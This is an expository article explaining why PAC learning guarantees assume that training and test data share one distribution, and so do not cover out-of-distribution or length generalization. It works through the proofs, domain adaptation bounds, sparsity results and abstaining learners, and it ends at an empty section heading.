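# Why PAC learning guarantees do not cover out-of-distribution generalization such as length generalization

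## What a PAC guarantee says and how it is proved

Suppose engineers train a model on sums of numbers with up to five digits, then give it ten-digit numbers to add. What can they conclude from learning theory about its answers to the longer sums?

Learning theory is the mathematical study of when a program that has seen finitely many examples will be right about new ones. Leslie Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984) laid the groundwork for its best-known framework, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A PAC guarantee is a proof that a learner with enough examples will, with high probability, choose a rule that makes few errors on new examples from the same source. Ten-digit sums do not come from the source that produced the engineers' training data, so no PAC guarantee covers them. The condition about the source is easier to notice in the proof, which is short, than in the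 statement of the theorem.

### The definition

The *input space* X is the set of all inputs the task allows. For addition, it contains every pair of whole numbers, of any length. A *distribution* D over X gives the probability of each input. The engineers' training distribution might be uniform over pairs of numbers between 0 and 99,999, which makes 10 billion pairs equally likely and gives any pair with a longer number probability zero. The *true rule* f assigns the correct answer to each input, and the *hypothesis class* H is the set of rules from which the learner (the training algorithm) can choose.

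The learner receives m examples. Each consists of an input that D generates independently of the others, together with the answer that f assigns to it. The *training error* of a rule h is the fraction of these m examples on which h and f disagree. Its *true error* is the probability that they disagree on a fresh input from D:

error_D(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)], with x drawn from D.

Rosasco's lecture slides, *Statistical Learning Theory*, treat the test set as infinite, with all data coming from one fixed and unknown distribution. True error is the error rate on this test set. Engineers can compute the training error but not the true error, which the theory is meant to bound.

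The accuracy parameter ε is the largest true error that the engineers will tolerate. An ε of 0.01 allows 100 million wrong answers among the 10 billion pairs, and these can all fall in one region. For example, a rule that fails whenever the first number is below 1,000 and is otherwise right has a true error of exactly 0.01. The confidence parameter δ is the probability, over the random choice of training examples, that the learner produces a rule with true error above ε. This can happen because a random sample may be unrepresentative. About 5 percent of the engineers' sums involve no carrying, so three independent examples have roughly a 1 in 8,000 chance of showing no carry at all. A learner with that sample could not distinguish proper addition from a rule that adds each column separately and drops the carries.

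Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, a standard textbook, put the pieces together as follows. A hypothesis class H is PAC learnable if there are a learning algorithm and a function m_H(ε, δ) with this property: for every ε and δ between 0 and 1, for every distribution D, and for every true rule f that some member of H matches on D with probability 1, the algorithm needs only m_H(ε, δ) independent examples from D, with answers from f, to return a rule h such that

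error_D(h) ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

They state this for rules with yes-or-no answers. Addition has many possible answers, but the proof for finite classes depends only on whether two rules disagree, so it also covers addition.

Valiant's own definition was somewhat different. He studied logical formulas that classify an input as an instance of a concept or not, and in the basic version the learner's random examples were all positive. The learned formula could reject a small share of the true instances but could never accept a non-instance. He used a single parameter, h, for both ε and δ, and remarked that two separate parameters would be more precise. He also required the algorithm to run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows at most as a fixed power of the problem size. Haussler's *Overview of the Probably Approximately Correct (PAC) Learning Framework* keeps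 that requirement, while Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David leave it out of the definition and ask only how many examples suffice. The treatment of the distribution has not changed since 1984. Valiant allowed D to be any distribution and used the same D to generate the examples and to weigh the errors.

### The proof for a finite class

Let H be a finite hypothesis class that contains the true rule, and let the learner return a rule in H with zero training error. Such a rule exists because the true rule makes no errors. A rule in H is *bad* if its true error is above ε, and it *survives* the sample if it agrees with the true rule on all m training examples. The learner can return a bad rule only if that rule survives, so it is enough to bound the probability that at least one bad rule survives.

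Fix one bad rule h. On a single training example, h disagrees with f with probability above ε, since that is what a true error above ε means. It therefore agrees with probability below 1 − ε. The examples are independent, so these probabilities multiply:

Pr[h survives m examples] ≤ (1 − ε)^m ≤ e^(−εm).

The last step uses the inequality 1 − ε ≤ e^(−ε). The rule that drops the carries is easy to rule out because its true error is about 0.95, so the probability that it gets ten random examples all right is about 1 in 10 trillion.

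Nobody knows in advance which bad rule might slip through, so the argument has to cover all of them at once. The union bound, a basic fact of probability, does this: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. There are at most |H| bad rules, where |H| is the number of rules in the class. Hence

Pr[some bad rule survives] ≤ |H| · e^(−εm).

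The engineers want this probability to be at most δ. Setting |H| · e^(−εm) ≤ δ and taking logarithms gives the number of examples that is enough:

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

With that many examples, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every bad rule gets at least one of them wrong. In that case, whatever rule the learner returns has a true error of at most ε. *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) gives the whole argument in one paragraph.

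Suppose H contains 2^100 rules, as many as 100 bits can specify, and ε = δ = 0.01. Then ln|H| is about 69.31 and ln(1/δ) is about 4.61. Their sum is 73.92, and dividing by 0.01 gives 7,392 examples. A rule with a true error of 0.01 fits all 7,392 examples with a probability of only about 5 × 10^(−33). Multiplying this by the number of rules, about 1.3 × 10^30, gives about 0.007, which is below δ.

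The price of changing each quantity is very uneven:

| Rules in the class | ε | δ | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 7,392 |
| 2^100 | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 8,314 |
| 2^100 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 73,920 |
| 2^1000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 69,776 |

Raising the confidence takes few extra examples, because the required sample size grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. Each extra bit in the description of the rules adds about 69 examples at ε = 0.01. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's example of a finite class is the set of all predictors that a C++ program of at most a billion bits can implement. For that class, the formula gives about 69 billion examples at the same ε. As Haussler notes, a class that contains every possible labelling of the inputs makes it trivial to fit the data, and the learner then needs a sample about as large as the input space, so learning from fewer examples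 requires restricting the class.

The proof does not depend on how the learner chooses among the surviving rules, so the bound is the same whether it picks the simplest or the strangest.

The proof uses the data distribution D in two places. The first is the survival probability, where the factor 1 − ε bounds the chance that a bad rule agrees with the true one on a training input drawn from D. The second is the definition of error, which determines which rules count as bad and what is guaranteed about new inputs. The union bound and the count of rules do not involve D. If a rule h has true error above ε, the proof infers that h mislabels each training example with probability above ε. This step is valid because both probabilities refer to D. It no longer follows if the true error is measured on a different test distribution.

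### Infinite classes and the VC dimension

For an infinite class, ln|H| is infinite, so the formula gives no finite sample size. But some infinite classes are easy to learn. Blumer and colleagues give the example of a man's "medium build", which they define as a weight of 150 to 185 pounds and a height of 5'4" to 6'0". On a chart of height against weight this is a rectangle, and there are infinitely many rectangles. A learner who knows only that the concept is some rectangle can take a random sample of men, each marked as medium build or not, and return the smallest rectangle that encloses the positive examples.

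This rectangle always lies inside the true one, so its only errors occur in the margin between the two. To bound them, we mark off a strip along each inner side of the true rectangle, just wide enough to have probability ε/4. (If the whole rectangle's probability is below ε, the error is too.) If the sample contains at least one man in each strip, the margin has probability at most ε. A given strip is empty with probability at most (1 − ε/4)^m, so the probability that at least one of the four is empty is at most 4e^(−εm/4). Therefore (4/ε) ln(4/δ) examples suffice, which is 2,397 for ε = δ = 0.01.

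Each strip has a fixed probability, so its width in pounds or inches depends on the population. Where few men fall near an edge, the strip is wide, and the learner's rectangle may stop well short of the true boundary. This gap adds little error, because few men in the *same population* will fall in it.

For classes more complicated than rectangles, a general measure of richness called the *Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension* replaces the number of rules. A class *shatters* a set of inputs if its rules can label that set in every possible way, and its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. For example, each rule in the class of intervals on a line answers yes inside its interval and no outside. This class shatters any two points, because an interval can cover both, only the left one, only the right one, or neither. It cannot shatter three points, because any interval that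 includes the outer two also includes the middle one. The VC dimension of intervals is therefore 2, although there are infinitely many intervals. Rectangles with sides parallel to the axes have VC dimension 4. The class of all finite unions of intervals can pick out any subset of any finite set of points, so its VC dimension is infinite.

Blumer and colleagues proved that, apart from trivial classes and under a mild technical condition, a class is learnable in the PAC sense, with running time left aside, exactly when its VC dimension is finite. If the dimension is d, then a sample of size

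m ≥ max( (4/ε) log₂(2/δ), (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε) )

is enough for any learner that returns a rule from the class with zero training error.

Their proof adapts the survival argument to infinite classes. An infinite class can have infinitely many bad rules, so a union bound over rules is useless. They imagine a second sample, also of size m and also from D. If a bad rule survives the first sample, it will probably make at least εm/2 mistakes on the second. But both samples come from the same distribution, so the 2m inputs are equally likely to have arrived in any order. The chance that a random shuffle puts all of a rule's mistakes in the second half, when there are at least εm/2 of them, is at most 2^(−εm/2). The union bound now has to cover only the possible labellings of these 2m inputs. A class of VC dimension d can produce at most (2em/d)^d of them once 2m is at least d, where e is the base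 of the natural logarithm. That number grows as a power of m while the probability shrinks exponentially, so their product tends to zero as m grows. The shuffling step shows the assumption of a single distribution even more clearly than the finite proof does. If one sample contained short sums and the other long ones, the possible orders would no longer be equally likely.

Conversely, the number of examples that a learner needs must grow in proportion to d. To see why, suppose that the class shatters d points and that D is uniform on them. A sample of m examples reveals the answers for at most m points. For each unseen point, half of the labellings that fit the sample assign it yes and half assign it no, so any answer the learner gives there is wrong for half of the candidate true rules. Averaged over the candidates, the error is at least (d − m)/(2d). This bound holds for every algorithm,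 so keeping the error small requires m to grow with d. Skalse (2023), in *VC Theory Overview*, observes that the upper and lower bounds are nearly equal, so the VC dimension nearly determines how much data is needed in the worst case.

Using the VC dimension sometimes gives a much smaller bound than counting the rules. Consider rules that take n yes-or-no features, add up a weight for each feature that is present, and answer yes if the total passes a threshold. There are at least 2^(n(n−1)/2) such rules, so the finite-class bound grows with n². Their VC dimension is only about n, so the bound from Blumer and colleagues' theorem grows with n. That bound can still be much larger than necessary. For rectangles at ε = δ = 0.01, it is 33,102 examples, nearly fourteen times the 2,397 given by the strip argument.

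Part of the slack comes from the definition, which has to hold for the worst-case true rule and distribution. Haussler describes the resulting curve of error against sample size as the upper envelope of all the learning curves the algorithm could produce. Nobody can observe that envelope in an experiment, and the curve for any particular task lies below it. The gap is far larger for neural networks, whose VC dimension tends to grow with the number of weights.

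### When no rule in the class is right

So far we have assumed that the true rule is a member of H, or at least indistinguishable from one on D. A learning problem with this property is called *realizable*. Often there is no reason to believe that a problem is realizable, because the labels may contain mistakes or the inputs may leave out something that matters. In Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's running example, a newcomer to an island judges papayas by colour and softness, but two papayas of the same colour and softness may well taste different.

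*Agnostic* PAC learning drops the assumption. D becomes a distribution over pairs of an input and an answer, so that the same input may come with different answers on different occasions. Since no rule in H need be accurate, the guarantee is relative to the best one available:

error_D(h) ≤ (lowest error_D of any rule in H) + ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.

If 5 percent of the answers in the engineers' data are random misprints, so the best rule in the class is wrong 5 percent of the time, then an ε of 0.01 bounds the learned rule's error at 6 percent.

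The proof has to change, because one mistake no longer rules a candidate out. The learner now picks the rule with the lowest training error, and the argument shows that for every rule in H at once the training error lies within ε/2 of the true error. If that holds, the chosen rule is at most ε worse than the best: half of ε for the possibility that the chosen rule looks better than it is, and half for the possibility that the best rule looks worse than it is. For a single rule, a standard result on averages (Hoeffding's inequality) puts the probability of a larger deviation at no more than 2e^(−ε²m/2). A union bound over a finite class then gives

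m ≥ (2/ε²) ln(2|H|/δ).

The important change is that the required sample size now grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. For 2^100 rules and ε = δ = 0.01, it rises from 7,392 examples to about 1.49 million, because estimating an error rate to within a percentage point takes far more data than seeing a rule make a single mistake. Skalse explains that for infinite classes, finite VC dimension is again necessary and sufficient for learnability, with a sample size proportional to (d + ln(1/δ))/ε².

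Agnostic learning drops the assumption that the hypothesis class contains a hypothesis with zero error, but it still assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution. The training sample comes from D, and the errors on both sides of the inequality are errors on D.

### What "distribution-free" means

Researchers often call PAC bounds *distribution-free*. The finite-class and VC bounds depend on the hypothesis class, the way of scoring errors and the sample size, but not on D, a property that Sutherland (2025) describes as striking in the course notes *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch*. The engineers therefore need not know or assume anything about how their sums are distributed. Theorists can also prove bounds for one particular distribution, and these come closer to the learning curves that people see in practice. Haussler cautions that such bounds may be very sensitive to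 the distribution and unreliable if the actual one differs slightly.

What the bounds do assume is that one distribution serves for both training and testing. Skalse makes the point directly: although the guarantee must hold for all D, the error is relative to the same D that produced the training data. An input that is rare in training must then be rare in testing as well. Written out, the theorem has this form:

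For every distribution D, a learner that trains on a sample from D has, with probability at least 1 − δ, an error of at most ε on the same distribution.

The misreading moves the words "for every" to a different place:

In the realizable setting, where some hypothesis in the class has zero error on D, a PAC learner that trains on a large enough independent sample from D has, with probability at least 1 − δ, an error of at most ε on D.

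The misread version is much stronger. If the learned rule is wrong about even one input, its error is 1 under a distribution D′ that always produces that input. So for any ε below 1, the claim holds only if the learner finds a rule that agrees with the true one on every input. PAC learning does not require this, as Skalse notes, and a learner can keep meeting the PAC standard without ever proposing the true rule.

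In the medium-build example, the 2,397 examples suffice if the learner samples jockeys and its users apply the rectangle to jockeys, or if both groups are basketball players. The theorem gives no guarantee for a rectangle learned from jockeys and applied to basketball players. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) compares the assumption that training and test examples come from the same distribution to a promise that the exam will contain only "types of problems that were covered in class".

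*In-distribution generalization* is accuracy on new inputs from the distribution that produced the training data. *Out-of-distribution generalization* is accuracy on inputs from a different distribution. *Length generalization* is accuracy on inputs longer than any in the training data, such as ten-digit sums after training on five-digit sums.

Valiant saw the restriction as part of the idea. His paper's closing remarks say that teacher and learner need to agree only on the overwhelming majority of natural inputs, those that occur in the world, and that their behaviour on unnatural ones "is irrelevant". He concluded that philosophical arguments that depend on unnatural hypothetical situations may be meaningless. But for the engineers, a ten-digit sum is an ordinary input, even though the training data contained none.

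## What happens to the guarantee when the test distribution changes

### A feature that never varies in training

As before, D is the training distribution. Let D′ be the distribution of inputs on which the learned rule is later used. Suppose that every input has two features, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, and that the true rule is f = x₁, which ignores x₂. Suppose also that x₂ is always 0 under D. A learner might return f, but it might just as well return h = x₁ XOR x₂, where XOR ("exclusive or") gives 1 when exactly one of the two features is 1. Because h and f differ exactly when x₂ is 1, h has a training error of 0 and a true error of 0 on D, but an error of 1 on any D′ in which x₂ is always 1.

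Aaronson and colleagues give the example of a neural network that learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs whose top-left pixel is always red. If the next photograph has a yellow pixel in that corner, the PAC theorems do not rule out that the network will start mistaking cats for dogs, though nobody seriously expects a real network to do so.

More training data from D would not help, because h makes no mistakes on inputs from D and so fits a sample of any size. The finite-class bound holds whichever rule the learner picks among those that fit the sample, but the choice matters on D′, where one of these rules is always right and another is always wrong. Even with both distributions, the sample and the hypothesis class fixed, the error on D′ depends on the learner's *inductive bias*, meaning its preference for some rules over others that fit the training data equally well.

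The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised this problem in 1946. In Aaronson and colleagues' version, an object is "grue" if it is green until January 1, 2030, and blue thereafter. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, so the evidence fits both "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue". The date has the same role as x₂, since all the observations come from one side of it.

Goodman argued that "grue" seems more complicated than "green" only because our vocabulary requires a date to define it. People who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen" (blue until 2030, green thereafter) would find "green" contrived, since they could define it only as "grue until 2030 and bleen thereafter". Similarly, for a learner that prefers simple rules, whether x₁ or x₁ XOR x₂ counts as simpler depends on how its designers chose to write rules down.

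### The weight ratio

One way to restore the guarantee is to assume that whatever is common in testing is not too rare in training. Ben-David, Shalev-Shwartz and Urner introduced a measure of this in 2012, in *Domain Adaptation—Can Quantity Compensate for Quality?* Their *weight ratio* is the smallest ratio of training probability to test probability, over all events with test probability at least ε:

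ρ(ε) = min Pr_D[E] / Pr_D′[E], over all events E with Pr_D′[E] ≥ ε.

(Strictly, the ratio is an infimum, since there may be no smallest value.) It is at most 1, because the event "any input at all" has probability 1 under both distributions, and it equals 1 if the two distributions are the same. It is 0 if some event has probability ε or more under the test distribution but probability 0 under the training distribution.

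With this definition Aaronson and colleagues repair the proof in two lines. Assume that the true rule is in the hypothesis class and is the same in training and testing. Take a rule h whose error on D′ is at least ε, and let E be the set of inputs on which h and f disagree. Then Pr_D′[E] ≥ ε, so the definition of ρ gives

error_D(h) = Pr_D[E] ≥ ρ · Pr_D′[E] ≥ ερ.

A rule that is bad on the test distribution must therefore be wrong on at least a share ερ of the training distribution. The rest of the finite-class proof goes through with ερ in place of ε, and the number of examples that is enough becomes

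m ≥ (1/(ερ)) (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

The same substitution works in Blumer and colleagues' theorem for classes of finite VC dimension.

For the class of 2^100 rules with ε = δ = 0.01, a weight ratio of 0.001 raises the requirement from 7,392 examples to about 7.4 million. Suppose that one in a thousand men in the medium-build sample is a basketball player, that the rest are jockeys, and that people will apply the rule only to basketball players. If no player has the build of a jockey, ρ is 0.001. A sample of 7.4 million men includes about 7,400 basketball players, roughly the number the learner would need if it trained only on players. The larger requirement in this example therefore reflects only how rare players are in the sample, and the theorem does not account for any extrapolation from jockeys to players.

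When ρ is 0, the formula gives no sufficient number of examples, however large. The transition can be abrupt. Suppose that most test inputs come from D, but a small share comes from a region that never occurs in training. With the same class and ε = δ = 0.01:

| Share of test inputs never seen in training | ρ(0.01) | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7,392 |
| 0.5% | 0.50 | 14,711 |
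| 0.9% | 0.10 | 73,255 |
| 0.99% | 0.01 | 731,881 |
| 1% | 0 | no number |

If less than 1 percent of test inputs come from the region that training never produces, the learner can be wrong about all of them and still meet the guarantee, as long as it is accurate enough elsewhere. At 1 percent, errors in that region alone can equal the whole error allowance, ε. A larger ε would restore the guarantee, but no training sample can guarantee an error below the share of test inputs that training never produces, unless we know something more about the rules in the class.

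The XOR example has ρ = 0, since x₂ = 1 has test probability 1 and training probability 0. Aaronson and colleagues concede that most cases people care about in practice are like this, with test inputs that could not have appeared in training.

### Adding up the differences between two distributions

*Domain adaptation* is the study of learners that are trained on one distribution and tested on another, usually on the same task. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) gives the typical example of a spam filter that learns from a user's office mail and then sorts the same user's private mail. The filter's designers have office messages marked as spam or not spam, and perhaps some unmarked private messages.

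The best-known bound in this field, which Shai Ben-David and several co-authors published in its full form in 2010, allows the two distributions to differ in any way and adds up the consequences. For every rule h in the class,

error_D′(h) ≤ error_D(h) + disc(D, D′) + λ.

The term error_D(h) is the error on the training distribution, which an ordinary PAC bound controls.

The *discrepancy*, disc(D, D′), measures the difference between the two distributions using the rules in the class H. Any two rules g and g′ from H have some probability of disagreeing under D and some probability of disagreeing under D′. The discrepancy is the largest gap between these two probabilities over all pairs of rules in H. It is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1.

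The *joint error* λ is the lowest value of error_D + error_D′ that any rule in H achieves. It is small if one rule works well on both office and private mail, and large if the same kind of message is spam in one mailbox and welcome in the other, because then no single rule can classify it correctly in both.

To prove the bound, let h* be the rule that achieves the joint error. On D′, h can be wrong only where it disagrees with h* or where h* is wrong, so

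error_D′(h) ≤ Pr_D′[h ≠ h*] + error_D′(h*).

By the definition of discrepancy, replacing D′ with D in the first term changes its value by at most disc(D, D′). The hypotheses h and h* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so Pr_D[h ≠ h*] ≤ error_D(h) + error_D(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound, where λ is the sum of the two errors of h*.

An earlier version of the bound used the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that D and D′ give to the same event. Redko and colleagues point out that this distance ignores the hypothesis class, which makes the bound very loose, and that nobody can estimate it from finite samples for arbitrary distributions. The discrepancy is never larger than the total variation distance, and for a class of finite VC dimension, designers can estimate it from unlabelled inputs by training a classifier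 to tell the two sets of inputs apart. For rectangles, with a million unlabelled inputs from each distribution and δ = 0.01, the sampling correction in the bound is about 4.4 percentage points. But λ depends on the answers in the test distribution, so the designers have to assume that it is small.

A richer hypothesis class is more likely to contain a rule that works on both distributions, which lowers λ, but it also contains more pairs of rules that can reveal a difference between D and D′, which raises the discrepancy. Redko and colleagues illustrate this with two intermingled sets of points that linear classifiers cannot separate but nonlinear ones separate fairly well.

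In the cat-and-dog example, the rules x₁ and x₁ XOR x₂ never disagree under D and always disagree under D′, so the discrepancy is 1, its largest possible value. The bound then permits an error of 100 percent, even for a learner that returns x₁ and gets every test photograph right. Such a bound is *vacuous*, meaning no better than what guessing achieves. A sharper calculation would not help, because the bound applies to every rule in H at once. Both rules have zero error on D, and the discrepancy and λ do not depend on which one the learner picked, so the bound is the same for both. It must be at least 1 because x₁ XOR x₂ is wrong on every test input. Aaronson and colleagues object that a small discrepancy is far too strong a condition and that realistic shifts almost never satisfy it. Any change in an irrelevant feature will violate it if the class contains rules that use that feature.

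### What no algorithm can guarantee without test labels

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that, in general, a cleverer algorithm cannot avoid the error from the discrepancy or λ, even by studying the unlabelled test inputs before choosing a rule. The learner in the paper gets labelled examples from D and unlabelled inputs from D′. The paper examines three assumptions: that the discrepancy is small, that λ is small, and *covariate shift*, which means that a given input has the same answer in training and testing and only the frequencies of inputs change. Much work on domain adaptation relies on covariate shift. It holds for addition, since two numbers have the same sum in training and testing.

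Covariate shift with a small discrepancy is not enough for the guarantee to carry over to the test distribution. Suppose 2,000 evenly spaced points on a line are numbered in order. The training distribution is uniform over the odd-numbered points, and the test distribution is uniform over the even-numbered ones. The hypothesis class consists of threshold rules, which output yes below some cut-off and no above it. Two threshold rules disagree only on the interval between their cut-offs, and the numbers of odd and even points in any such interval differ by at most one. The discrepancy is therefore at most 1/1,000.

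Suppose the correct label at every odd point is no, and consider two possible worlds, one where the label at every even point is also no and one where it is yes. Covariate shift holds in both worlds because no point occurs in both training and testing. The learner sees the same data in both worlds, with the odd points labeled no and the even points unlabeled. Any answer it gives at an even point is therefore right in one world and wrong in the other. Its error rates in the two worlds add up to 1, so for any sample, its error is at least 1/2 in at least one of them. So for every algorithm and every sample size, there is a world in which the error is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2.

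Assuming that λ is small would exclude the world in which the even points are all yes, because no threshold can answer yes at the even points and no at the odd points between them. But covariate shift with a small λ is not enough either. In this construction, the training inputs are spread over the interval from 0 to 1. Their answers are yes below 0.97, no between 0.97 and 0.99, and yes again above 0.99. The test inputs all lie above 0.99, where they alternate with the training inputs without sharing any points. The test answers are all yes in the first world and all no in the second.

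In each world, some threshold rule does well on both training and test inputs. A cut-off at 1 is wrong on 2 percent of training inputs in the first world, a cut-off at 0.97 is wrong on 1 percent in the second, and neither is wrong on any test inputs. So λ is at most 0.02 in both worlds, but a learner cannot tell from the training data which world is the real one. The discrepancy is now large, at about 0.99, because the test inputs all fall in a stretch that contains only 1 percent of the training inputs.

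*Reweighting*, a popular remedy, is also unreliable in this construction. It gives more weight to training examples that resemble the test inputs. Here, nearly all the weight goes to the training examples above 0.99, whose answers are all yes, so the learner answers yes to every test input. Those answers are all right in the first world and all wrong in the second. Ordinary training, without weights, selects the cut-off at 0.97 because it has lower training error, and its test answers are all wrong in the first world and all right in the second. A learner with only these data has no basis for choosing between the two methods.

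Ben-David and colleagues remark that adaptation clearly works in practice, for animals and people as well as machines. Their theorems rule out a proof that assumes covariate shift and only one of the other two conditions, and that uses no labelled test examples. If the discrepancy and λ are both small, the 2010 bound already guarantees that the simplest algorithm succeeds, and assuming covariate shift does not improve the bound.

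The weight ratio is 0 in both constructions because the sets of points are disjoint, but Ben-David and Urner (2012) showed in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that much of the difficulty remains under very strong assumptions about how the two distributions are related. They assumed covariate shift and that some rule in a small class is perfect on the test distribution, yet the total number of examples required still grows without limit as the input space gets larger. The weight-ratio theorem avoids this growth because it also assumes that a rule in the class is right on the training distribution. In some settings, though, Ben-David and Urner found that the large sample can consist mostly of unlabelled test inputs, which are easy to collect, while the number of labelled examples returns to the usual dependence on the VC dimension.

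With enough labelled test examples, the learner has an ordinary PAC problem on D′. Redko and colleagues describe how to mix these examples with the original training data in a way that minimizes the bound. Let d be the VC dimension and A the sum of λ and the discrepancy, including its sampling correction. Once the learner has about d/A² labelled test examples, it should ignore the original training data, because including it would loosen the bound. For d = 100 and A = 0.1, the threshold is about 10,000 examples.

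### Rules that depend on few features

In the cat-and-dog example, changing the corner pixel does not affect a rule that ignores it. This suggests a different approach, in which a theorem could compare the two distributions only on the features that matter. Aaronson and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind.

Their inputs have n features, and a rule is *k-sparse* if it depends on at most k of them. Let d be the VC dimension of the rules available for a fixed choice of k features. Suppose that the true rule f is k-sparse and that the learner trains on

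m ≥ C · ((d + k log n)/ε) · log(1/(δε))

examples from D, where C is a constant. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every k-sparse rule h that fits all the training data has an error of at most ε on *every* test distribution D′ that agrees with D on the features used by f or h. On all other features, D′ may differ from D in any way at all. The total variation distance between them can even be 1, its maximum.

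The proof first uses the ordinary PAC theorem to bound the probability under D that h and f disagree. Whether they disagree on an input depends only on the features in use, so if those features have the same joint distribution under D′ as under D, disagreement is equally likely under both.

The term k log n accounts for not knowing in advance which k features matter, and it is small. It comes from the number of ways to choose k features out of n, which is at most n^k. Suppose there are a million features, and each choice of ten allows 2^100 rules. With ε = δ = 0.01, the finite-class formula gives 21,208 examples, compared with 7,392 if the ten features were known in advance. Doubling the number of features would add about 700.

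If D and D′ agree only approximately on the relevant features, the guarantee depends again on the weight ratio, now measured on those features alone. If this ratio is at least r, rε replaces ε in the sample size. When no rule in the class is perfect, an agnostic version bounds the test error by at most (opt + λ)/r + ε, where opt is the lowest error that any rule in the class achieves on D. With opt = 0.05, λ = 0.1 and r = 0.5, this bound is already 0.3 + ε.

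The guarantee requires the training and test distributions to match on the features that the learned rule uses, as well as on those that the true rule uses. The XOR example shows why. The true rule uses only x₁, which may have exactly the same distribution in training and testing, but a learner that returns x₁ XOR x₂ will be wrong on every test input. If k is 1, the class does not contain the XOR rule, so this failure cannot occur. If k is 2, the class contains both rules and both fit the training data, so the theorem covers the shift in x₂ if the learner returns x₁ but not if it returns the XOR rule.

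To apply the theorem to a particular test distribution, engineers must therefore know which features the learned rule uses. They can read these off a short explicit formula. But a neural network that takes a whole photograph as input usually depends at least slightly on every pixel, so the theorem requires D and D′ to be identical, as the original PAC theorem did. The engineers must also know which features the true rule uses, or at least that none of them has shifted.

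Goodman's objection applies here as well. If the features are the date and whether a stone is an emerald or a sapphire, the rule "emeralds are green, sapphires are blue" uses one feature, and the grue rule uses two. But if we replace the second feature with one that has the same value before 2030 and the opposite value afterwards, the grue rule uses only the new feature, and the green rule also needs the date. Aaronson and colleagues accept this dependence as a premise. They propose that the world reaches a learner through distinguished features, such as separate channels for sight and sound. They relax the premise somewhat with a second theorem, for rules that depend on a few weighted sums of the features instead of a few individual ones. Rotating the coordinate system does not affect that version, but swapping green for grue is not a rotation. The second theorem may also require more training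 examples, because the VC dimension can now grow in proportion to n instead of log n.

Aaronson and colleagues studied the effect of sparsity in practice using United States census data. They trained a linear classifier on 81,451 records from California to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then tested it on 58,797 records from Texas. They varied how many of the 711 data columns the classifier used by adjusting a penalty on the weights. Its accuracy in Texas (averaged over the two classes) was 81.7 percent with 8 columns, peaked at 86.8 percent with about 102, and fell to 77.3 percent with about 702. On held-out records from California, the classifiers with 102 and 702 columns were almost equally accurate, at 87.5 and 87.6 percent, so testing only on Californians would not have revealed the drop. The result is consistent with the theory but doesn't confirm its central condition,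 because the researchers compared the two states one column at a time, whereas the theorem concerns the joint distribution, and because nobody knows which features the true rule uses.

### Learners that may decline to answer

All the guarantees so far require the learner to answer every test input. If it may decline to answer some of them, some guarantee is possible for arbitrary test inputs, even when ρ is 0.

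A naive version of this idea is to answer only when all the rules that fit the training data agree. In a realizable problem, such a learner is never wrong. But it may almost never answer, even on inputs from the training distribution. For example, suppose the rules are intervals on a line and every training answer is no. Any new point lies in some tiny interval that contains no training points, so the rules that fit the training data disagree about it.

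*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives a method that abstains less readily and uses the unlabelled test inputs to decide where. The learner first picks a rule h that fits the training data. It then searches the class for another rule that also fits the training data but disagrees with h on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs. If it finds one, it abstains wherever the two disagree and repeats the search on the remaining test inputs. When no such rule is left, it answers the remaining inputs with h.

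In a realizable problem, the true rule also fits the training data, so it is a candidate in every search. When the search ends, h can disagree with the true rule on at most a fraction ε of the test inputs that the learner answers. This holds for any collection of test inputs, including one that an adversary chose.

The method also limits refusals on ordinary inputs. Each round removes more than a share ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. For ε = 0.01, the method involves at most 100 rules, counting h, and each fits the training data. For a class of 2^100 rules and 739,199 training examples, the finite-class bound implies that, with probability at least 99 percent (δ = 0.01), every rule that fits the training data has an error of at most 0.0001 on D. The 100 rules together can therefore make the learner refuse at most 1 percent of inputs from D. In general, with n training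 examples, n test inputs and a class of VC dimension d, the error rate on test inputs and the refusal rate on inputs from D are both at most about √(d/n), ignoring logarithmic factors.

The learner can refuse to classify any number of test inputs that are unlike the training data. In the cat-and-dog example, x₁ and x₁ XOR x₂ disagree on every photograph with a yellow pixel, so the learner would refuse to classify any of them. It would avoid getting every answer wrong, but it would also give up the correct answers that everyone expects from a real network.

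*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) lets the learner accept or reject the test set as a whole. The learner receives labelled training examples and unlabelled test inputs, then either accepts and returns a rule or rejects and reports that the distribution has shifted. If it returns a rule, that rule must, with high probability, have low error on the test distribution. To stop the learner from rejecting everything, the definition also requires it to accept with high probability when the test inputs come from the training distribution. If the distribution has shifted, the learner may reject even when the shift is harmless.

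This approach can be computationally feasible when estimating the discrepancy is not, because estimating the discrepancy means searching over pairs of rules. Klivans and colleagues have efficient algorithms for several classes, including halfspaces (rules that answer yes on one side of a flat boundary), when the training inputs follow a known distribution such as a Gaussian. For some of these classes, the algorithm only has to compare averages of products of a few features in the two sets of inputs. The efficiency therefore depends on an assumption about D that the original PAC guarantee does not make. When no rule in the class is perfect, the guarantee also includes λ, which cannot be estimated from unlabelled data.

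### When a mismatch is an advantage

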